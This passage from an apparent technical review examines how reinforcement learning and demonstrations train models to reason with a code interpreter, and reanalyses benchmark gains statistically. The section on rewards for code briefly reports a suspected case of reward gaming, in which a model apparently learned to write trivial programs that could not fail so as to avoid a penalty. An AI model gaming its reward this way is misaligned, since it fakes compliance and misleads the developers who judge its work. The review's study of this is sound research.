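Cheng and colleagues traced the second failure to a mismatch between the fast inference engine that generates rollouts during reinforcement learning and the separate training engine that computes updates. Both engines use the same weights, but they round numbers differently, so they give the same token slightly different probabilities. The mismatch was about five times larger for the epoch-16 version than for the epoch-8 version. Their explanation is that the overtrained student had absorbed quirks of its teacher and more often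 produced tokens to which it assigned very low probabilities.

The experiment covers three checkpoints of one model, so it doesn't show how wide the safe range is. Its result agrees with what Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues found for models trained without tools.

### Why unlikely tokens cause collapse

The size of each update depends on the ratio between the probability that the current model gives a token and the probability that the model had when it wrote the rollout:

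$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}$$

Suppose rounding raises a token's probability by 0.001. A token at 0.500 moves to 0.501, and the ratio of the two stays close to 1. A token at 0.0005 moves to 0.0015, and the ratio becomes 3. Small discrepancies therefore cause large updates on tokens to which the model gave a low probability. The usual safeguard is to clip the ratio, but clipping has no effect when the attempt failed and the ratio has risen.

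Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleTIR*, found a second factor in the size of the update. For a sampled token $c$ it is

$$\sqrt{1 - 2P(c) + \sum_j P(j)^2}$$

where $P(j)$ is the probability of each candidate token. In an invented case, the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. The factor is 0.14 if it samples the first and 1.27 if it samples the second, nine times as much.

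Tool use makes unlikely tokens more common. Interpreter output looks different from the text the model learned to write, and it stays in the context even when developers mask it from the loss. Xue and colleagues show a trajectory in which the model's own text becomes less predictable after each output, until its fourth turn is nonsense. Training ran smoothly when they limited the model to one program per attempt, but became unstable, with spikes in the gradients, when they allowed several.

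A garbled ending also penalizes the sound steps before it, because the whole attempt gets one reward. The model can learn from this that it is safer to stop after one program.

Xue and colleagues dealt with both problems by excluding from the update any attempt that contains a *void* turn, which is a turn with neither a complete program nor a final answer. Void turns typically happen when the model stops too early or starts repeating itself. Excluding these attempts kept training stable, but filtering directly on unlikely tokens or on high ratios did not, partly because suitable thresholds were hard to find.

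Cheng and colleagues changed the timing of the updates instead. At first they split each batch of rollouts into four parts and updated the model after each part. From the second update on, the model was learning off-policy, from rollouts an earlier version of itself had written, and training soon collapsed. Making one update per batch, so that every rollout came from the current model, largely fixed this. For the 30B mixture-of-experts model, they also recorded which experts handled each token during generation and used the same experts during training. This further reduced the mismatch between generation and training and raised the final score.

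### Which habits survive

A model can also keep its accuracy during reinforcement learning but lose its tool use. Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this in *PRIOR* with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images as well as text. The model could use one tool to enlarge part of an image and another to run Python. They built three sets of 2,000 demonstrations with roughly equal total length but different numbers of tool calls. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on each set, then gave every copy the same reinforcement learning, with rewards only for correct answers. The accuracy columns pool 6,431 questions from five benchmarks.

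| Calls per demonstration | Reasoning before each call | Answers using a tool, before | Answers using a tool, after | Final accuracy with tools | Final accuracy without tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 623 tokens | 67.7% | 75.0% | 67.7% | 67.7% |
| 2 or 3 | 302 tokens | 58.5% | 20.8% | 67.7% | 70.6% |
| 4 or more | 161 tokens | 50.6% | 5.4% | 66.2% | 68.9% |

The copy trained on the most calls almost stopped making them. The three copies' final accuracy with tools differed by at most 1.5 points, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference in tool use.

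Hu and colleagues explain the pattern with a simplified model of training. Let $I$ be the share of attempts that call a tool, $C$ the accuracy of those attempts, and $D$ the accuracy of the attempts that call none. If training only shifts probability between attempts the model can already make, then

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = I(1 - I)(C - D)$$

Reinforcement learning increases tool use only where attempts that call a tool succeed more often than attempts that don't. If half the attempts call a tool and succeed 30% of the time, while the rest succeed 60% of the time (invented figures), tool use declines from the start, even though the tool-using attempts are getting better. The equation leaves out the possibility that the model learns to write programs it could not write before, so it describes the pressure on tool use better than it predicts how often the trained model will use tools.

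Hu and colleagues suspected that the many-call demonstrations failed because each call had so little reasoning before it. To test this, they kept only the 320 of the 2,000 demonstrations with the most reasoning per call and repeated them to match the original amount of training. Final accuracy rose from 66.2% to 69.8%.

Much of this gain came from other properties of the selected examples. A random selection with the same mix of sources, tools, calls and lengths reached 68.4%, which leaves 1.4 points for the reasoning itself. In a more direct test, Hu and colleagues cut about half of the reasoning before each call in another filtered set of 720 demonstrations, leaving the calls and answers unchanged. Accuracy fell from 67.9% to 65.9%. Choosing demonstrations by their total amount of reasoning did not work, because a demonstration can have a high total just because it contains many barely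 explained calls.

The filtered demonstrations also taught the model to use its programs' output. GPT-6.1 Sol judged samples of tool-using answers after reinforcement learning. On MathVista, a visual mathematics benchmark, the model trained on the filtered demonstrations used a successful program's output correctly 71.3% of the time, compared with 41.9% for the model trained on the full set.

The benefit of the tools remained small. They lowered the original model's score by 2.7 points and raised the filtered model's by 1.2, and the tools may not account for all of that gain. On ChartQA, a benchmark of questions about charts, the filtered model scored 1.0 point higher with tools but used them on only 0.6% of questions, so at least 0.4 points must have come from something else, such as the prompt or chance.

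*ASTER* (2026) seems to contradict these results, because it reports that reinforcement learning worked well when it started from a small set of demonstrations with many calls. Those demonstrations include a plan before each program and an interpretation of the output afterwards, which Hu and colleagues think explains the difference. In their own experiment, total length was fixed, so more calls left less room for reasoning around each one.

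### Rewards and penalties for code

If a developer adds a bonus of $b$ to the reward for each attempt that calls a tool, the last factor in the same equation becomes $C + b - D$. With a bonus of 0.1, tool use would keep growing even where it lowered accuracy by nine percentage points. Cheng and colleagues encouraged tool use with hard problems instead of a bonus, partly because the size of a bonus is difficult to tune.

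They started with about 20,000 problems from competition books and puzzle sites and kept 4,325 whose answers a program or model could check reliably. DeepSeek-Speciale, a much stronger model, had solved each of these in fewer than six of eight attempts.

Penalties for failed code have had mixed results. Li, Tang and colleagues wanted to stop their 1.5B models from running one broken program after another, so they used the reward

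$$R = R_a + \omega R_c$$

where $R_a$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $R_c$ is −1 if every program in the attempt failed and 0 otherwise. With $\omega = 0.1$, the student trained on opening-sentence examples peaked at 43.1% on AIME 2024, compared with 37.9% without the penalty. The student trained on targeted prefixes peaked at 41.0%, compared with 38.3%. These are the best scores each run reached on the test itself, which flatters all four, and the larger gap amounts to about 25 attempts out of 480.

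With $\omega = 0.5$, accuracy jumped to 41.4% at step 60 and then dropped sharply. Li, Tang and colleagues conclude that a heavy penalty discourages the model from experimenting with code. But they ran this test on a different fine-tuned model, so the penalty's size may not be the only cause of the instability.

Li, Zou and Liu also tried a penalty of 0.5 for any answer with code that failed to run, but saw no improvement. They suspect the model learned to write trivial programs that could not fail. Feng and colleagues did not reward working code, partly because they feared such tricks, and their model still learned to write longer programs.

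### When the tasks vary widely

Mathematics competition problems are fairly uniform. Chen, Liu and colleagues trained models on 107 kinds of reasoning and planning task and tested them on 37 others. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the score by up to 27.4 points when models trained on a single task, but by only 3.3 points when they trained on all 107.

They attribute this to problems that are too easy or too hard. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, the useful signal from a group of attempts is proportional to $p(1-p)$. With five attempts per problem, as in their training, a model that succeeds 2% of the time fails all five attempts in about 90% of groups and learns nothing from them. Their remedy has four steps:

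1. The fine-tuned model answers each problem 20 times, using four strategies that range from pure prose to code with guidance from a second copy of the model.
2. The researchers score the problem's potential as $4p(1-p)$, which is 1 when half the answers are right and 0 when all or none are.
3. They sort the problems into four groups of equal size by this score.
4. Training starts with the highest group and adds another every 150 steps.

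The table gives average scores on the 37 test tasks.

| Model | Untrained, with interpreter | After fine-tuning | After ordinary reinforcement learning | After staged reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | 44.4% | 60.1% | 63.6% | 72.4% |
| 7B | 38.1% | 57.0% | 60.6% | 66.6% |
| 3B | 20.1% | 48.0% | 51.5% | 58.0% |

Chen, Liu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning added 3.4 points with the ordinary method and 9.3 with the staged one, averaged over the training and test tasks. At every model size, the demonstrations contributed more than reinforcement learning did, and the smallest model depended on them most. When the team skipped fine-tuning, even staged reinforcement learning produced little improvement. The 14B student needed reinforcement learning to score slightly higher than GPT-4o, which wrote the demonstrations and scored 70.9% with its own interpreter.

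The potential score doesn't fully capture which problems are worth training on, because it gives a problem solved once in eight attempts the same score, 0.44, as one solved seven times in eight. Li, Tang and colleagues found the harder problems clearly better for training their 1.5B model. In the 14B experiment, sorting by difficulty alone reached 66.4%, which was worse than sorting by potential, so a score that combined the two might do better than either.

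### Starting without demonstrations

Li, Zou and Liu skip the demonstrations because, they argue, fine-tuning on a stronger model's trajectories confines the student to that model's ways of using the tool. They trained Qwen2.5-Math base models, which had no instruction tuning, directly with reinforcement learning on 28,740 problems, and allowed one program per attempt. The 7B version scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, ten points above the best model of the same size in their comparison that was trained to reason in prose. Allowing two programs added about two points on average.

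Their scores on five tests average 56.1%, 8.7 points above Alibaba's instruct model with a tool, but they report an average of 62.1% and a gain of 14.7 points.

Xue and colleagues went further by starting from the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B base model, which scored 3.2% on AIME 2024 when reasoning in prose and 1.7% with a tool. After reinforcement learning, it scored 50.5% with the tool, compared with 22.1% for their prose baseline. They also argue that imitation limits discovery, citing habits that emerged without examples, such as checking one method against another.

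These habits are weak evidence for leaving out the demonstrations, because they also appeared in models that had started with demonstrations. Feng and colleagues saw such models repair their programs, and Chen, Liu and colleagues saw them check answers with code. Neither of the two teams that skipped the demonstrations compared its method with a version that included them. The closest comparison is between two 32B models. SimpleTIR-32B, trained from a base model without demonstrations, scored 59.9% on AIME 2024 and 49.2% on AIME 2025, while ReTool, which used demonstrations, scored 67.0% and 49.3%. ReTool also started from an instruction-tuned model, which may explain some of its lead.

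These models, too, already wrote some code before reinforcement learning. About 40% of the answers from Li, Zou and Liu's model contained code at the start of training, and that share doubled within 100 steps. Qwen3-30B-Thinking, by contrast, made at most one call to the interpreter in 400 attempts. At that rate, eight attempts at each of 4,325 problems would contain fewer than 90 calls, too few for reinforcement learning to build on.

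Several methods fall between the two positions. Xu and colleagues describe Effective CIR (Bai and colleagues, 2025) as reinforcement learning that builds up tool use gradually to balance exploration against stability. Its 7B model, also from the Qwen2.5-Math family, scored 42.3% on AIME 2024. According to Hu and colleagues, ICRL (Ye and colleagues, 2026) puts demonstrations in the prompt during reinforcement learning and gradually removes them. The model can then see what a tool call looks like without being trained to reproduce a teacher's exact words. DART inserts prefixes into the rollouts to get a reasoning model to write code.

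### Choosing a route

Demonstrations are most clearly needed when a model already reasons well in prose but rarely calls its interpreter. It makes too few calls to learn from, and its clumsy early programs seldom do better than its prose. A small model trained on many kinds of task also needs demonstrations, because without them it would fail every attempt in most groups.

Starting without demonstrations makes more sense when the base model has seen plenty of code and is weak in prose, when no suitable teacher exists, or when researchers want to see which strategies a model finds for itself. Keeping training stable will probably take effort.

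*SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) offers some support for using reinforcement learning alone in general tool calling, where the model picks functions and fills in their arguments. In 54 comparisons that trained and tested on different datasets, reinforcement learning alone was best in 29, fine-tuning alone in 19 and the combination in 6. However, each stage of the combined method used only half of the training data. The models were also instruction-tuned beforehand, so they could probably already call functions.

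For many developers, the decision to add reinforcement learning may depend on how much computing power they have. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned their models on one server with eight GPUs but used 64 GPUs for reinforcement learning. Chen, Liu and colleagues needed about 1,845 GPU hours to train their 14B model, even after they moved program execution to separate CPU machines. Developers without that much computing power can still get a useful part of the gain from demonstrations alone, and demonstrations provided the larger part for the three models in the table of mixed tasks.

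## How much do the models gain, and is the tool the cause?

The 2025 projects reported their gains mainly on the AIME competitions. The table gives each starting model's score without an interpreter, then the trained model's score with one. STILL-3-Tool-32B is by Chen and colleagues, and START is by Li, Xue and colleagues. CoRT-32B here is the model Li, Tang and colleagues trained on targeted prefixes, and TRICE-4B and TRICE-30B are the finished models of Cheng and colleagues.

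| Model | Starting model | Demonstrations | Attempts per problem | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STILL-3-Tool-32B (2025) | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 800 | 8 | 70.4% → 81.7% | 51.7% → 64.2% |
| START (2025) | QwQ-32B-Preview | 50,000 | 1 | 50.0% → 66.7% | 40.0% → 47.1% |
| CoRT-32B (2025) | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 830 | 16 | 72.9% → 76.7% | 59.0% → 67.1% |
| TRICE-4B (2026) | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | from a pool of 65,000 | 8 | not reported | 82.5% → 96.7% |
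| TRICE-30B (2026) | Qwen3-30B-Thinking | from a pool of 65,000 | 8 | not reported | 88.8% → 99.2% |

The TRICE models also went through reinforcement learning, while the other three had only fine-tuning. TRICE-30B answered correctly in 238 of 240 attempts at AIME 2025, the same score as its teacher, gpt-oss-120b, so that exam can no longer distinguish between good models. On BeyondAIME, which leaves more room for improvement, TRICE-30B rose from 65.9% to 82.5% and TRICE-4B from 54.3% to 71.3%. On IMOAnswerBench, a set of olympiad problems, TRICE-30B scored 80.3%, three points above its teacher.

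### What thirty problems can show

Each year's AIME has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. A model that makes one attempt at each and gets half of them right has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 30}$, or about 9 points. More attempts per problem reduce this error, but not by as much as it might seem. If the model solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$, and makes $k$ attempts at each of $N$ problems, the standard error is

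$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left(\operatorname{Var}(p_i) + \frac{\operatorname{mean}\big(p_i(1-p_i)\big)}{k}\right)}$$

More attempts reduce only the second term. The first comes from the choice of problems, so only more problems can reduce it. Suppose a model always solves ten of the 30 problems, never solves another ten, and solves the remaining ten half the time.

| Uncertainty about the model's score | 1 attempt per problem | 16 attempts per problem |
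|---|---|---|
| On these 30 problems | 5.3 points | 1.3 points |
| On problems of this kind in general | 9.1 points | 7.6 points |

Sixteen attempts therefore measure quite precisely how the model does on one exam, but are much less useful for predicting how it will do on the next one. Comparisons between two models on the same exam are more precise than the bottom row suggests, because a problem that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other.

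The measured gain also depends on the sampling method. Chen and colleagues' headline result on AIME 2024 is 86.67%, or 26 of 30 problems. They used greedy search, in which the model always picks the most likely next token and so makes one attempt per problem. The starting model scored 60% with greedy search, so the gain is 26.7 points. Averaged over eight random samples, the gain is 11.3 points.

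START's 47.1% on AIME 2025 is odd for a different reason. The first version of the paper reports greedy decoding, which can't give 47.1% on 30 problems, since 14 correct answers would give 46.7% and 15 would give 50%. In the version published at EMNLP, Li, Xue and colleagues report averaging 16 attempts per problem, which fits the score, since 226 correct answers out of 480 gives 47.1%. That version also lowers START's score on AIME 2024 from 66.7% to 64.8%, though an appendix still has the old figure.

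The size of the gain is still unclear, even with the new averages. QwQ-32B-Preview's scores on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023 are identical to the decimal in both versions of the paper, which would be very unlikely if the team had sampled the model again. The published table probably compares START's average over 16 attempts with a single attempt by QwQ-32B-Preview.

### The same model in different hands

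Three teams tested R1-Distill-Qwen-32B without a tool before training on it, and their results show how much a score depends on who measures it.

| Team | Attempts per problem | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 1 (greedy) | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Chen and colleagues | 8 | 70.4% | 51.7% |
| Li, Xue and colleagues | 16 | 72.3% | 54.2% |
| Li, Tang and colleagues | 16 | 72.9% | 59.0% |

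The random-sampling scores on AIME 2025 differ by up to 7.3 points, which is almost as large as the 8.1-point gain that Li, Tang and colleagues report for CoRT-32B on the same exam. Chance explains part of this difference, and prompts, answer checking and serving software may explain the rest.

Li, Tang and colleagues also re-evaluated STILL-3-Tool-32B. They ran its original evaluation script on their own machines, with 16 attempts per problem, and got 76.7% on AIME 2024 instead of 81.7%. Random sampling could produce a five-point gap, but not often. Their score for the starting model was also higher than Chen and colleagues' score, so the gain from training fell from 11.3 points to 3.8 on AIME 2024 and from 12.5 to 5.4 on AIME 2025. They were testing a competitor's model, but the higher baseline reduced their own gains as much as it reduced the competitor's.

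With 16 attempts per problem, the different ways of training this model give similar gains. The published version of *START* reports that its method gained 3.3 points on AIME 2024 and 9.1 on AIME 2025 when applied to this model. CoRT-32B gained 3.8 and 8.1. Fine-tuning on demonstrations added roughly 3 to 4 points on AIME 2024 and 5 to 9 on AIME 2025, less than the headline figures from early 2025 suggest.

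### A firm saving and a doubtful gain

Li, Tang and colleagues compared CoRT-32B with its starting model using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the per-problem differences between the two models by size and checks whether those favouring one model outweigh those favouring the other. The 36.3% reduction in tokens had a p-value below 0.001, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The 3.8-point accuracy gain had a p-value of 0.055, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. If the two models were equally accurate, a difference at least this large would appear about one time in 18.

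The 3.8-point gain is also an equally weighted average over five benchmarks, while the p-value comes from a test that pools all the problems. MATH500 has 500 problems and OlympiadBench has 675, but the two AIME exams and AMC 2023 have about 100 between them. CoRT-32B gained only 0.8 and 0.9 points on the two large sets. Weighted by the number of problems, its gain is about 1.2 points, which is closer to what the test examined. The gains are largest on the small competition sets, where they are hardest to measure.

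The 1.5B model gained 7.4 points of accuracy after reinforcement learning (p = 0.013). This gain is more secure, but the tool may not have caused it. DeepScaleR, which was trained from the same 1.5B starting point by reinforcement learning in prose, averaged 56.3% on the five benchmarks. The two models that Li, Tang and colleagues trained with an interpreter averaged 56.4% and 58.3%. The comparison isn't controlled, because the training data and the amount of training differed, but it suggests that most of the gain could be achieved without a tool.

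### START's control run

A trained model could improve just because it practised on more questions. Li, Xue and colleagues tested this by training a second copy of QwQ-32B-Preview on the same questions as START, but in prose. The untrained model answered each question 32 times without a tool. The team removed wrong and repetitive answers, kept at most one per question, and fine-tuned the model on what remained. These are the scores from the first version of the paper:

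| Benchmark | Before training | Prose control | START |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 50.0% | 53.3% | 66.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 40.0% | 33.3% | 47.1% |
| AMC 2023 | 80.0% | 82.5% | 95.0% |
| MATH500 | 90.6% | 91.8% | 94.4% |
| GPQA | 58.1% | 58.5% | 63.6% |
| LiveCodeBench | 41.4% | 42.1% | 47.3% |

The control solved one more problem than the untrained model on AIME 2024 and two fewer on AIME 2025. START beat the control on all six benchmarks. Of the 600 problems in the four mathematics sets, the control solved about 518 and START about 544. That gap is more than two standard errors even if the two results are treated as independent, so START's advantage is probably real.

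The control rules out extra practice as the explanation, but it was unlikely to gain much, because it trained on answers that the same model had written in its usual style and so had little to learn from them. START's examples came from START-0, which had learned from prefixes that suggested checking the approach or trying another method. START may have picked up better reasoning habits from these examples, along with the use of Python. Li, Xue and colleagues don't report START's scores with the interpreter switched off, which would show how much those habits helped.

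### Writing code and running it

Chen and colleagues did make that comparison, testing their fine-tuned models both with an interpreter and in a version where the models wrote programs but nothing ran them. The table gives results for the model trained on 800 examples from R1, with eight attempts per problem.

| Benchmark | Before training | Code written but not run | Code run |
|---|---|---|---|
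| AIME 2024 | 70.4% | 73.3% | 81.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 51.7% | 58.8% | 64.2% |
| HMMT 2025 | 33.0% | 43.8% | 45.4% |

Running the code accounts for about three quarters of the gain on AIME 2024 but very little of it on HMMT. Averaged over the three exams, the model gained 6.9 points without execution and another 5.1 with it. The model trained on 3,000 examples made by injecting prefixes gained 3.7 points without execution and another 6.1 with it.

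Chen and colleagues suggest that writing code makes a model's reasoning more structured even if the code is never run. But the 800 examples came from R1, a much stronger model, so the student may simply have learned to reason better from R1's prose. The injected examples fit this explanation, because the student's own model wrote them and they produced a smaller gain without execution.

*Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (Tong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also counts against the idea that writing code helps by itself. On 40 kinds of algorithmic task, models that wrote a program and had a computer run it scored 31.6 points higher than models that reasoned in prose. When the models wrote a program and worked out its result themselves, they scored only 0.15 points higher than with prose. When a language model turned the programs back into prose reasoning, performance was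 about the same as with ordinary prose. On these tasks, almost all of the benefit came from running the code.

Algorithmic tasks are unusually well suited to programs, so the 31.6-point difference is weak evidence of the size of the effect in competition mathematics, where finding the right idea is often the hard part. The result from Chen and colleagues may also overstate the value of execution. Without an interpreter, a model that has learned to write programs may make up their outputs and be misled by them, which would unfairly lower its score.

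### Switching the interpreter off

Cheng and colleagues give the fullest set of comparisons. On BeyondAIME, they report results for both models before and after training, each with and without the interpreter.

| Model | Without interpreter | With interpreter | Effect of the interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, before training | 54.3% | 50.3% | −4.0 |
| 4B, after training | 58.5% | 71.3% | +12.8 |
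| 30B, before training | 65.9% | 58.0% | −7.9 |
| 30B, after training | 71.0% | 82.5% | +11.5 |

The interpreter lowered both models' scores before training and raised them by more than 11 points afterwards. BeyondAIME has 100 problems and the trained models made eight attempts at each, so chance is unlikely to explain differences this large. The final scores required both the tool and the training.

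TRICE-4B gained an average of 3.5 points across the five mathematics benchmarks with the interpreter off, and a further 10.5 with it on. TRICE-30B gained 5.7 points with it off and a further 9.1 with it on. Between three fifths and three quarters of the total gain therefore depends on running code. APEX 2025, one of the five benchmarks, is much too small to interpret separately. Its scores are all multiples of 1/72, which suggests nine problems with eight attempts each, so TRICE-30B's rise from 0% to 16.7% there would be 12 successful attempts.

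These figures may overstate the tool's benefit, because the same training taught the models to rely on it. On AIME 2025, TRICE-4B scored 79.2% without the interpreter, below the 82.5% of the model it started from. A model given the same amount of training entirely in prose might have done better than either. Cheng and colleagues report no such model, so their comparison shows how much TRICE depends on its interpreter, which differs slightly from how much an interpreter adds to the best available training.

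They also applied their training to GLM-4.7-Flash, a model that could already use tools. Its average with an interpreter rose from 71.6% to 80.3%. It had the interpreter both before and after the training, so the 8.7-point gain must come from better tool use, better reasoning, or both.

The comparison with larger models is less informative. TRICE-30B scored 82.5% on BeyondAIME and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 76.8%, but DeepSeek-V3.2 had no interpreter in that test, although its developers trained it to use one.

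Some test problems may also have been in the training data. AIME 2025 took place in February 2025, months before Alibaba released the Qwen3 models that Cheng and colleagues started from. Leaked problems would raise scores before tool training as well as after, so they would distort the final scores more than the gains. Cheng and colleagues removed duplicates from their reinforcement learning problems but don't report checking them against the test benchmarks. Li, Xue and colleagues did filter their training questions for overlap with the tests.

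### Gains by difficulty and subject

START's programming gains on LiveCodeBench depend heavily on difficulty. The share of easy problems solved stayed at 92.3%. For medium problems it rose from 46.0% to 84.6%, but for hard ones it rose only from 10.2% to 12.2%. Li, Xue and colleagues suggest that the model could already solve easy problems without testing its code, and that a few rounds of debugging were not enough for the hard ones.

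The jump on medium problems comes from only a few problems. START's overall score rose by 5.9 points on 112 problems, so it solved six or seven more. If the medium group gained 38.6 points, it can have contained only about 15 problems, and START solved five or six more of them than before. The pattern makes sense for a tool that finds mistakes in nearly correct programs, but there are too few problems to tell how strong it is.

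On GPQA's science questions, START improved from 73.8% to 80.0% in physics and from 41.9% to 47.3% in chemistry, but stayed at 68.4% in biology. Physics questions often require calculation, while biology questions depend more on knowledge. Search-o1, a model that can search the web, scored 78.9% in biology. Both biology scores correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 19, so Search-o1's lead may be only two questions.

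CoRT-32B's result in chemistry is similar, rising from 40.6% to 47.5% on GPQA questions. START gained between 1.1 and 2.4 points on three other tests that Li, Xue and colleagues tried, which covered logic, university-level theorems and word problems about tables.

The TRICE models trained only on mathematics, and they also improved on science and programming:

| Benchmark | 4B before | TRICE-4B with tool | 30B before | TRICE-30B with tool |
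|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierScience (scientific problems) | 27.5% | 42.0% | 44.9% | 53.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 64.4% | 68.8% | 71.2% | 75.4% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 51.4% | 55.6% | 61.5% | 73.2% |

Cheng and colleagues compare the starting models without a tool with the trained models using one, so the table doesn't separate the effect of the interpreter from the effect of training. Training added 3.5 and 5.7 points in mathematics with the interpreter off. The gains on GPQA-Diamond, 4.4 and 4.2 points, are about that size, so better reasoning in prose could account for all of them. The 14.5 points that TRICE-4B gained on FrontierScience are harder to explain without the interpreter, especially because many of those problems require computation.
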